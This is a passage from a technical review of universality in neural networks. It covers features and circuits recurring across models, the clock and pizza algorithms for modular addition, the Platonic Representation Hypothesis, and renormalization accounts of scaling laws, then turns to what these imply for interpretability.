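Induction heads formed in language models of many sizes. Chris Olah and colleagues had earlier noticed that curve detectors also recur in the early layers of many image classifiers. In 2020 they proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar networks learn similar features and circuits. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had already asked in *Convergent Learning* (2015) whether networks that perform equally well also compute in the same way, and the answer depends on what we compare.

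### What two networks could have in common

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that universality can refer to several levels of description. Most of the evidence concerns one of four properties.

| Shared property | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| Neurons | Correlate single units of the two networks over many inputs |
| Features up to rotation | Look for a rotation that turns one layer's activations into the other's |
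| Algorithm | Identify the intermediate steps in each network and intervene on them |
| Similarity structure | Compare which inputs each network places close together |

Suppose one network stores two independent properties of the input, *x* and *y*, in separate units, while another stores (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*y* − *x*)/√2. The second pair is the first rotated by 45°, so both networks contain the same information and place inputs at the same distances from one another. Yet no unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with a unit in the other. The mismatch is far greater in wide layers. After a random rotation of 4,096 uncorrelated units, a typical unit's best match has a correlation of about 0.06.

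Two networks can also use the same algorithm but have different similarity structures. The modular-addition network described earlier places the numbers from 0 to 112 on several circles, each with its own frequency *k*. On the circle with *k* = 14, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105. On the circle with *k* = 35, they are 42 and 71. If one network used only the first circle and another used only the second, they would add in the same way but represent different numbers as similar.

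In a very wide random layer, the weight and bias variances determine how correlated the activations for two inputs are. Two untrained networks this wide with the same settings therefore have nearly the same pattern of similarities between inputs, even though neither has learned any features and their units don't match.

### Neurons that recur

Li and colleagues trained the same image classifier on ImageNet four times, each from different random weights. All four networks reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the most correlated unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so each network had some features that no single unit in the other reproduced. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

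When Li and colleagues required every unit to have its own partner, some pairs matched much less well. This could happen if one network used six units to represent human faces and another used five, leaving one unit without a counterpart. Further comparisons supported this explanation. Groups of units in different networks covered the same low-dimensional subspaces, but the individual units differed. The networks therefore agreed more closely on small groups of units, up to a rotation, than on single units.

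Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison across five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Using 100 million tokens of text, they found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. A search over so many candidates always finds some correlation, so they repeated the search with each layer randomly rotated and subtracted the highest correlation they found that way. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, exceeded 0.5. They also applied the method to Pythia-160M.

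| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.3% |

Gurnee and colleagues chose identical architectures and data to make universality as likely as possible, so these shares should be lower for models that differ in more than their seed. They acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. Size alone doesn't explain the differences in the table, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons. The low shares also don't show that the models learned different things, since the same information could be spread over different combinations of neurons.

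The universal neurons are unusually easy to describe. Most are inactive on most tokens and occasionally respond strongly. Some respond to a particular letter, to medical text, or to any token that follows a comma, and one lowers the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early, and more than 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Removing them raised the loss significantly. But Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so a fair test would compare this with the effect of removing other neurons with equally large weights.

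### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons may be the wrong units to compare. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each item as a candidate feature and can compare two models by correlating these features instead of neurons. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues paired features from different language models by correlating their activations, and found significant similarities in how the paired features were arranged relative to one another.

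Such comparisons need a baseline, because an autoencoder is itself a trained network. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same language model, changing only the random seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. A feature that appears in one model's dictionary but not another's may therefore reflect the autoencoder's seed rather than a difference between the models. Differences in dictionary size can also cause mismatches. Greenspan and colleagues note that a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several finer ones, which then have no single counterpart in a smaller dictionary.

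An overlap of 30% has at least two possible explanations. The model might have more features than one autoencoder's dictionary can hold, so each autoencoder finds a different sample. If every feature were equally likely to be found, the model would have about 131,000/0.3, or 440,000, features. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Alternatively, each autoencoder may divide up a continuous space differently, with no fixed list of features to find.

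A third autoencoder would help describe the overlap between the first two. If every feature were equally likely to be learned, the third should contain about 30% of the features that the first two share. If it contained nearly all of them, the model would have a core of features that autoencoders find reliably, along with many others that depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of decomposing activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

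### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can work out the whole algorithm. The Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found adds numbers by adding their angles on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the clock algorithm. It requires multiplication, since

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

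and a transformer can use its attention layer to multiply. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. In some of them, they replaced the learned attention with constant attention, which can only add up the two inputs. These networks also learned the task, but with a different algorithm.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The average for 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. Both sums are 4 on this clock, and every pair with that sum has its average on the line between 2 and 8. The network therefore only has to work out which line a point is on. This takes absolute values instead of products, and ReLU units can easily compute those. The score for a possible answer *c* is

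|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor alone is the clock's score. The first factor weakens the pizza algorithm because it is zero for opposite points. The midpoint between 5 and 11 on the clock face, for instance, is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on the next. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

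Two measures distinguish the algorithms. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's score depends mainly on *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 in a typical constant-attention network and 0.85 in a typical network with learned attention. Gradient symmetricity is 1 if small changes to the two inputs always affect the output in the same way, as they do when the network only adds the inputs. It was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the one with learned attention. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in each circle's outputs, and the clock formula explained 75%.

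Zhong and colleagues then varied the proportion of learned attention continuously. As it rose, networks changed from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks changed at a higher proportion. They call this an algorithmic phase transition. However, they drew the boundary by fitting a statistical classifier to the runs and did not test whether the change sharpens with network size, so their evidence can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. Some networks near the boundary may also use both algorithms at once.

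The two algorithms also cover only a minority of the trained networks. In one-layer transformers, 34% of runs had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and in transformers with two to four layers only 6 to 12% did. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves. Networks that fail the test may still use circles, because the test examines the directions of greatest variation, where two circles of equal strength can mix.

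### Groups and cosets

Addition on a clock is an example of what mathematicians call a group. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a version of the Fourier algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For addition on a clock, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a separate representation.

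In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix. The score for *c* is the trace of this final product, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. If *c* is correct, the final product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm, though their choice of representations varied. Among 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, most used two representations, typically a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional one, but others used more or different ones. They call this weak universality, in which networks draw their circuits from a shared family, and found evidence against strong universality,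 in which networks would all learn the same circuits.

For addition modulo a prime, symmetry rules out the strong form of universality. Doubling every number turns each correct sum into another correct sum but changes the frequencies, so training favors no frequency over the others. Modulo 113, there are 56 frequencies and 3.8 million ways to choose five of them.

Even the weak form has been disputed. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up for rearrangements and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the one-dimensional case, where each matrix is +1 or −1. Instead, the networks used cosets, which are sets of elements such as all the rearrangements that move the object in position 1 to position 3. If the first rearrangement does this and the second moves the object in position 3 to position 5, the combination moves the object in position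 1 to position 5. This leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers, and four such facts are enough to identify the right one.

It is hard to tell from a network's outputs which of the two accounts is right. For the most commonly learned four-dimensional representation, the trace is the number of objects that the correct answer and the candidate move to the same place, minus one. A network could compute this number by multiplying matrices or by counting matching cosets. Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of two representations explained 85% of the variation in one network's outputs, but this fits both accounts. They also recovered the entries of the product matrix from the hidden units, but combinations of coset facts contain those entries too. Deciding which algorithm the network uses requires evidence about how the hidden units compute these values.

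### One algorithm or one geometry

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a generalized form of cosets explains modular addition as well. On a clock with 91 hours, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify it: only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A prime number of hours has no such factors, but a unit tuned to one frequency still responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on the corresponding circle, which they call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one of these sets, and several sets together identify the correct sum. On this view, the clock and pizza algorithms are two implementations of the same abstract algorithm.

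According to the theory, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. By the paper's formula, seven random frequencies on a 113-hour clock have at least a 50% chance of scoring the correct answer above every other answer by a margin of a quarter of its score. Ten frequencies are enough for a clock with ten times as many hours. In trained networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. Replacing the first-layer units with idealized waves also left accuracy unchanged in most of the settings tested.

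Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding break this pattern by learning every available frequency, which is 29 for a 59-hour clock. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Their description is also so general that we can't use it to predict which frequencies a particular network uses or which sums it answers with the least confidence.

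Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that transformers with constant and learned attention implement the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures to add modulo 59. All of the networks learned a single embedding that they used for both inputs. The analysis assumes that each first-layer unit tuned to a given frequency receives

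cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ),

a form that McCracken and colleagues had found to fit first-layer units well. The geometry then depends on the phases φ and ψ. If they are equal in every unit, these units encode only the sum of the two points on the circle, and their values lie on a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the units encode both points separately, and their values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A pure clock, which encodes only *a* + *b*, can't occur in this layer in either case.

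To estimate the phases, the researchers recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most strongly. Most units in both kinds of transformer had nearly equal phases. The distance between the two kinds' distributions was 0.02 to 0.03, where 0 means identical. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from that of a network that receives its two embeddings side by side and forms a torus. The researchers also examined two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, a clock and a pizza, and found a disc in both. Since adding the two points on a torus gives the disc, they regard all four architectures as variants of one geometry.

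In the same study, Zhong and colleagues' measures still separate the two kinds of transformer. The same kind of distance between them is 0.77 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. With learned attention, some units also contain a term that depends directly on the sum, as in a clock. The results count against the pure clock as a description of these networks and support a shared geometry in the first layer, but they don't show that the two kinds of transformer compute the sum in exactly the same way.

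### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can't yet compare large models circuit by circuit, so they compare which inputs the models represent as similar. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes it as the claim that models approach a single ideal representation of the world's statistical structure as they grow and improve, regardless of architecture, task, or whether they process images or text.

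Huh and colleagues measured how often two models agree on nearest neighbours. Suppose we have 1,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, we find the ten others that a vision model places closest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model places closest. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, which is well above chance but far from a common representation.

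Other measures compare similarities between all pairs of inputs, not only the closest ones. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its common form gives unrelated random activations a score of about *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the number of units in each network and *n* the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks score 0.09 if they have 100 units each and 0.8 if they have 4,000. The score rises with the number of units because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so in both networks each input resembles itself far more than any other input.

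Depth inflates scores in another way, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best score would typically be 2.6 standard deviations above the average with 144 pairs and 3.5 with 2,304. Larger models could therefore appear to converge even if they had nothing in common.

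Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs, so that photographs were paired with the wrong captions, and measuring the score the models would get by chance. After the correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, while agreement on nearest neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement on neighbours kept growing with scale, but agreement on the distances to them did not. For example, two models might both place a poodle closest to a terrier and a spaniel, yet disagree about how much further away a cat is.

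Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the global trend when applied to the best match over all layers. They consider global convergence an open question. They also point out that the original argument claims a very demanding kind of agreement but relies on neighbour overlap, one of the weakest criteria.

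*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models overwhelming, but sees no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that models approach a shared statistical description of their data rather than a single underlying reality. It warns that part of the measured alignment could come from chance correlations.

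Larger models may also agree more partly because they usually train on more data, so their training sets overlap more. If two developers each train on a random 10% of the same collection of web pages, about 10% of each model's data also appears in the other's, and the overlap rises to 80% if each uses 80%. Shuffling the inputs doesn't correct for this overlap, because it removes only chance agreement. A direct test would train pairs of models on the same data and on separate data, with equal amounts in both cases, and compare how their agreement grows with size.

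### Explanations without a critical point

Structure in the data or the task can explain many of these regularities. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in circles. Neural collapse, a general theory of classifiers, predicts that the classes will instead spread out as evenly as possible, which would take 58 dimensions for 59 numbers. A circle takes only two and has the same symmetry as the task. Photographs contain many edges, which is a plausible reason why the first layers of image classifiers matched best in Li and colleagues' experiment.

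Architecture and training favour some solutions over others. Constant attention favours the pizza algorithm, a trainable embedding reduces the number of frequencies the network uses, and weight decay favours small weights. Two networks that share these biases should resemble each other more than the task alone requires. Comparing networks that differ only in random seed can't measure this effect, because they all share the same architecture and training method.

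Averaging over many units can make networks agree without any training or tuning. In the untrained networks described above, the similarity between two inputs is an average over a layer's *N* units, so it differs between random networks by an amount proportional to 1/√*N*, or about 1.6% for 4,096 units. Shuffling inputs doesn't remove this agreement when both models receive the same images, so studies of such models should also report scores for untrained networks. Averaging can't explain why individual neurons recur across networks, or why a vision model agrees with a language model.

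*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists common representations among the universal phenomena of deep learning, and gives critical phenomena and renormalization as the corresponding examples from physics. This is an analogy, not evidence that networks with similar representations belong to a universality class.

Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If averaging is responsible, differences between seeds should shrink smoothly as networks get wider. If the task is responsible, changing its symmetry should change the geometry in every architecture that learns it. If a critical point is responsible, agreement between networks should weaken as a control parameter moves them away from it.

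## Universality in learning curves and scaling laws

Networks with different circuits can still improve in the same regular way as they grow. A neural scaling law describes this improvement. It states that the test loss, measured on examples outside the training set, falls as a power of the amount of training data, the number of weights or the amount of computation. For *n* training examples, it reads

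*L* = *L*₀ + *A n*^(−*b*),

where *L*₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much data the network receives. The exponent *b* determines how expensive progress is. Halving the reducible part, *L* − *L*₀, takes four times as much data if *b* is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if *b* is 0.1. According to Simon and colleagues, the final loss within one family of architectures depends predictably on just data, network size and computation.

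In physics, a universal exponent stays the same under some changes but not others. The exponents of the Ising model, for example, don't depend on the shape of the grid, but they do depend on the number of dimensions. To claim that *b* is universal, one must similarly specify which changes to the network or the data should affect only *A* (which would then be a metric factor) and which should affect *b*. A straight line on a logarithmic plot isn't enough to distinguish these two kinds of change.

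### From a power-law spectrum to a power-law curve

The simplest derivation of a scaling law uses kernel regression, which describes very wide networks in lazy training. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input by combining the answers for the training inputs, using a fixed function, the kernel, to measure how similar two inputs are. The kernel and the data distribution together define a series of functions of the input, called modes, and the target function is a weighted sum of these modes. The eigenvalue λₖ of mode *k* measures how easily kernel regression learns that mode.

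Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, start from a standard formula for the average prediction. After *n* examples, the method has learned a fraction

λₖ / (λₖ + σ²/*n*)

of mode *k*. The ridge σ² is the amount of noise that the method allows for in the training answers, and the formula holds when both the ridge and *n* are large. If λₖ is ten times σ²/*n*, the method has learned 91% of the mode, and if λₖ is a tenth of σ²/*n*, it has learned 9%. The method therefore learns modes with large eigenvalues first, and more data moves the threshold down the list.

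For many real datasets, the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, λₖ ∝ *k*^(−(1+α)), where α depends on the dataset. The method has learned half of mode *K* when λ_*K* equals σ²/*n*, so *K* grows as *n*^(1/(1+α)). Suppose that the squared weights of the modes in the target fall off in the same way as the eigenvalues. The error then comes mostly from the modes beyond *K*, and adding up their squared weights gives

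error ∝ *K*^(−α) ∝ *n*^(−α/(1+α)).

With α = 1, a ridge of 1 and 10,000 examples, *K* is 100 and the unlearned modes add up to about 0.01. With a million examples, *K* is 1,000 and the sum is about 0.001. A hundredfold increase in examples therefore reduces the sum about tenfold, which gives an exponent of 1/2. Allowing for partly learned modes near the threshold multiplies the error by about 0.79 but doesn't change the exponent.

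### Renormalizing the ridge

This formula fails if the ridge is small, because the modes that the method can't learn still affect the training answers. A pattern too fine to learn from *n* examples has much the same effect as random noise. Howard and colleagues calculate this effect using renormalization, where eigenvalues play the role that distance plays in a magnet.

They remove a thin slice of modes with the smallest eigenvalues and average over everything those modes could do. To leading order, the only effect on the remaining modes is to increase the ridge by the sum of the eigenvalues in the slice. They then remove the next slice, and so on. Once the removed eigenvalues add up to *c*, the effective ridge is

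σ² + *c*.

The procedure stops at the first learnable mode, whose eigenvalue equals the effective ridge divided by *n*. The amount of data therefore determines how far the coarse-graining goes, whereas a physicist coarse-graining a magnet can stop at any scale.

The removed modes produce a ridge even when there is no explicit one. Modes beyond *K* contribute about *K*^(−α)/α to it, and the stopping condition then gives *K* = α*n*. The number of learnable modes is now proportional to the number of examples, and the error falls as *n*^(−α) instead of *n*^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 1, a model can learn roughly 1,000 modes from 1,000 examples without an explicit ridge, but only about 32 with a ridge of 1.

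The exponent therefore depends on the ridge as well as the data. A small ridge can produce both exponents in a single learning curve. With α = 1 and σ² = 0.001, the contribution of the removed modes exceeds the original ridge up to about 2,000 examples and then falls below it. The error should fall roughly as 1/*n* before that point and as 1/√*n* well after it. An exponent fitted to data from both sides of that point would lie between the two and wouldn't describe either regime.

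Howard and colleagues present the zero-ridge calculation as a heuristic because it uses the approximation at the edge of its valid range. Its exponent does agree with an earlier result from a different method. They also assume that the modes are independent and normally distributed across the data. If the modes are weakly dependent, the effective ridge varies from input to input, so some training examples count more than others.

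### A field theory with interactions

Howard and colleagues remove modes but don't rescale the ones that remain, so they can't classify parameters as relevant or irrelevant. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel add this rescaling in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025). They remove all modes beyond *K*/ℓ from a list of *K* modes, then multiply the remaining mode numbers by ℓ so that the list again ends at *K*. They also let the squared target weights follow their own power law, *k*^(−(1+β)).

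They train their networks with weight decay and added noise until the weights settle into a fixed distribution. In the limit of infinite width, each mode fluctuates independently. At finite width, the modes interact, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent these interactions by a penalty proportional to the square of the total squared error, with strength *U*. The same term could describe a change to the loss function.

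In a standard field theory, each round of renormalization would multiply *U* by a single power of ℓ. Here different contributions grow at different rates, because the modes form a discrete list and the interaction couples all of them, however far apart. The exponent ranges from 2β − 1 to 2β, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues call a scaling interval. In the simplest case, β = 1 + α, so α = 0.2 gives an interval from 1.4 to 2.4. Halving the number of modes then makes *U* between 2.6 and 5.3 times as strong, so the interaction is relevant.

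Exact self-similarity breaks down for the same reason. The equations for how *U* and the ridge change contain ℓ itself, so they change as the procedure advances. As a result, the theory has no fixed point like the one that determines the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising class. Self-similarity also ends at the learnability threshold, because the data largely determine the modes below it.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues also argue that every interaction of this general type is relevant unless it contains explicit negative powers of the mode number. A magnet, by contrast, has only two relevant parameters, and almost none of its other small-scale details affect its large-scale behavior. Universality in these networks must therefore arise in a different way.

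This universality arises from having more data. As *n* grows, more modes become learnable, so there are fewer rounds of renormalization and *U* grows less. Two networks that differ in *U* therefore become more alike, and both approach the theory without interactions. Particle physicists call a similar property asymptotic freedom. In the limit of large *n*, the error has two parts. The part due to the average prediction falls as *n*^(−β/(1+α)), and the part due to random variation between trained networks falls as *n*^(−α/(1+α)).

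The approach to this limit can be extremely slow. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the larger part of the error eventually falls as *n*^(−1/6), while the slowest correction from the interaction falls as *n*^(−1/3). Making the correction ten times smaller relative to the error takes a million times as much data. Two networks could therefore share a limiting exponent but have visibly different slopes over any range of data we could test.

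To check the theory, Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated noisy training for 50 million steps, with these values of α and β and *U* = 0.05. The renormalized theory predicted the average error and the variance of each mode better than either the theory without interactions or a first-order correction to that theory. The largest discrepancies were near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes. They also used the theory to adjust the ridge and *U* of a system with 500 examples so that it would match one with 1,000. The errors agreed in the modes the systems shared.

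These simulations confirm the calculation for the model itself. For the scaling exponents, Peraza Coppola and colleagues compared an analytical approximation with a numerical solution of the same theory, and they leave the comparison with real networks to future work. The theory also assumes strong regularization, under which it predicts the same error on training and test data.

### Loss curves that collapse

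Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) started from experiments instead in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. A fixed amount of computation is enough to train a large network briefly or a small one for longer. Compute-optimal training uses the combination of network size and training length that gives the lowest final loss. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights to predict the next token in generated images or records of chess games, and seven-layer networks on an artificial regression task.

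For each network, they subtracted the irreducible loss from the whole training curve and divided the result by its value at the end of training. They also measured training time as a fraction *x* of the total. The rescaled loss is

ℓ(*x*) = (*L*(*x*) − *L*₀) / (*L*(1) − *L*₀).

The rescaling makes all curves equal 1 at the end of training, but it doesn't force them to agree earlier. Still, the curves for every network size were nearly the same. With a constant learning rate, the relative spread between rescaled curves was about as large as the spread between repeated runs of one network with different random seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the spread was smaller than this seed noise for as much as the last half of training, an effect Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse.

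The spread between the curves is smaller than the seed noise because each curve is divided by its own final value. A run that happens to have a high loss halfway through usually still has a high loss at the end, so the division cancels much of the chance variation. A falling learning rate adds little new noise late in training, which makes the cancellation more complete. If Qiu and colleagues had divided by the average final loss over many seeds, the spread would not have been below the seed noise.

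Small mistakes in how the training settings change with network size destroyed the collapse. For the chess models, Qiu and colleagues estimated that the number of training tokens should grow as the number of weights to the power 1.02. When they used 1.2 instead, the curves separated. A network with eight times as many weights would get 8.3 times as many tokens with the first exponent and 12 times as many with the second. In the regression task, using one learning rate for all widths also broke the collapse, even among small networks whose final losses were almost the same as before. Subtracting the wrong irreducible loss had a similar effect. The collapse is therefore a sensitive test of whether the training settings have been scaled correctly.

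The collapse follows from ordinary scaling laws. Suppose that, in suitable units, the loss of a network with *p* weights after *t* tokens is

*L* = *L*₀ + *t*^(−μ) + *p*^(−ν).

Computation is proportional to *t* times *p*. Minimizing the loss at fixed computation gives μ*t*^(−μ) = ν*p*^(−ν), so at the end of compute-optimal training the two reducible terms have the same ratio, *r* = ν/μ, at every size. The rescaled curve is then

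ℓ(*x*) = (*r x*^(−μ) + 1) / (*r* + 1),

which doesn't depend on *p*. If both exponents are 0.5, every network has 1.5 times its final reducible loss after a quarter of its training.

This formula fits the curves only when the learning rate is constant. For other schedules, Qiu and colleagues added an excess loss proportional to the learning rate and to the noise in the gradients. With a single fitted constant, this model predicted the loss of the image transformers for several schedules, sizes and training lengths. The excess changes the shape of the curve by the same factor at every size, so the curves still collapse.

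The result resembles finite-size scaling more than universality between different systems. Universality in physics is the stronger claim that two different materials share a curve once each is rescaled by its own metric factors. Qiu and colleagues compare different sizes of one architecture on one task, and each learning-rate schedule has its own curve. The curve in the formula also depends on the exponents μ and ν, so two tasks with different exponents would have different curves. The model sizes span only a factor of about eight, and Qiu and colleagues call for tests on larger models.

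### Percolation in the data

These derivations start from power laws. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, looks for the origin of those power laws in the data. Brill uses percolation to describe the structure of the dataset before any network trains on it, whereas Lubana and colleagues used it to explain a sudden step in training.

Below the percolation threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters, which Brill interprets as subtasks whose sizes follow a power law. Above the threshold, one connected structure dominates, and the network has to approximate a smooth function on it. Both regimes produce scaling laws. With separate subtasks, the loss comes from the subtasks the network hasn't learned yet, much like the tail of modes in kernel regression, while with one large structure, the loss comes from the gaps between training points. Halving the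 gaps on a surface of dimension *d* takes 2^*d* times as many points, which is 4 times for two dimensions and 1,024 times for ten.

The critical point in this account is a property of the data. In ordinary percolation, cluster sizes follow a power law over a wide range only near the threshold, so the first regime probably requires natural data to lie near that threshold. Brill tested the theory by training regression models on toy datasets generated from percolation simulations. Such tests can show that networks inherit a scaling law from data with this structure, but showing that photographs or text have the structure would require measuring their clusters directly.

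### How much belongs to the data

For kernel regression, we can write down the list of changes that a claim of universality requires.

| Change | Effect on the learning curve for large *n* |
|---|---|
| Multiply all eigenvalues by a constant | Different constant, same exponent |
| Double a non-zero ridge | Different constant, same exponent |
| Remove the ridge | Different exponent |
| Add a weak interaction between modes | Same exponent, with corrections that may fade slowly |
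| Change how fast the eigenvalues fall off | Different exponent |
| Change how fast the target weights fall off | The exponent can change |

The last two rows suggest that these exponents are much less universal than those of the Ising class. The exponents α and β in kernel regression can vary continuously, so each dataset and task could have its own scaling exponent. Two networks might then have the same exponent only because they learned from similar data. Simon and colleagues point out that many images and sounds have power-law spectra, and that word frequencies follow Zipf's law in many languages.

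The exponent depends on the architecture as well as the data, because the eigenvalues depend on both the kernel, which the architecture shapes, and the distribution of inputs. Feature learning can matter too. Peraza Coppola and colleagues cite a study of two-layer linear networks in which feature learning changed how fast the loss fell with training time when the target weights decayed very slowly. Simon and colleagues note that exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimizer. They conclude that nobody yet knows what determines the exponent, and that no theory reliably predicts it in advance across realistic settings.

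Researchers could separate these influences by training several architectures on the same artificial datasets and varying the spectrum of the inputs and the target independently. If the data determine the exponent, all architectures should have the same exponent on each dataset, and it should change by the predicted amount when the spectrum changes. The range of dataset sizes would have to be wide enough to rule out bends like the one caused by a small ridge.

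### What an exponent reveals about computation

A scaling exponent helps predict how much a network would improve with more data, but it provides very little information about how the network computes its answers. In kernel regression, the exponent depends on how fast the eigenvalues and target weights fall off, not on what the modes represent. Two networks could have the same learning curve even if the fifth mode distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes in one and singular from plural nouns in the other.

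The exponent doesn't determine the spectrum. By Peraza Coppola and colleagues' formulas, the limiting exponent is 1/2 both for α = 1 and β = 1, where the eigenvalues fall as *k*^(−2), and for α = 3 and β = 2, where they fall as *k*^(−4). Even the whole spectrum wouldn't determine how the modes relate to features. Greenspan and colleagues caution that the levels of detail a language model learns from text, such as topic and grammar, need not match an ordering by kernel eigenvalues.

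In Brill's two regimes, similar loss curves could come from very different computations. A network that learns separate subtasks might have a separate circuit for each, which researchers could study one at a time, while a network that approximates one smooth function might have no such parts. A smooth loss curve can't distinguish the two cases, because many abrupt steps can add up to a smooth curve. For example, if subtask *k* contributes to the loss in proportion to 1/*k*², and the network learns the subtasks suddenly and in order, then learning the 101st lowers the remaining reducible loss by only about 1%. Measuring the loss on each subtask separately would reveal the steps, but researchers would first have to identify the subtasks.

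## The argument from universality to interpretability

An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe without following a single molecule. A similar shortcut for neural networks would let interpretability researchers describe a model with billions of weights by measuring a few collective quantities. The argument that universality could provide one has four premises:

1. Trained networks fall into classes whose members share the same large-scale behaviour.
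2. A few relevant parameters determine that behaviour.
3. Researchers can measure those parameters in a real network.
4. The questions that interpretability researchers ask are about that behaviour.

If all four claims are true, researchers can answer their questions about a network without tracking every weight. Greenspan and colleagues, who want to base interpretability tools on renormalization, treat the first two as open questions.

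The argument works only if "behaviour" means the same thing throughout. But the first two premises are most plausible for broad statistical behaviour, such as how the loss falls with more data, while the fourth is most plausible for specific behaviour, such as which requests a model refuses.

### Shared classes and few parameters

The best evidence for shared universality classes comes from untrained networks, where different smooth activation functions give the same exponents near the order–chaos boundary. The evidence for trained networks is much weaker. Learning-curve exponents can vary with the dataset, and Bi and colleagues could not extract stable exponents for grokking.

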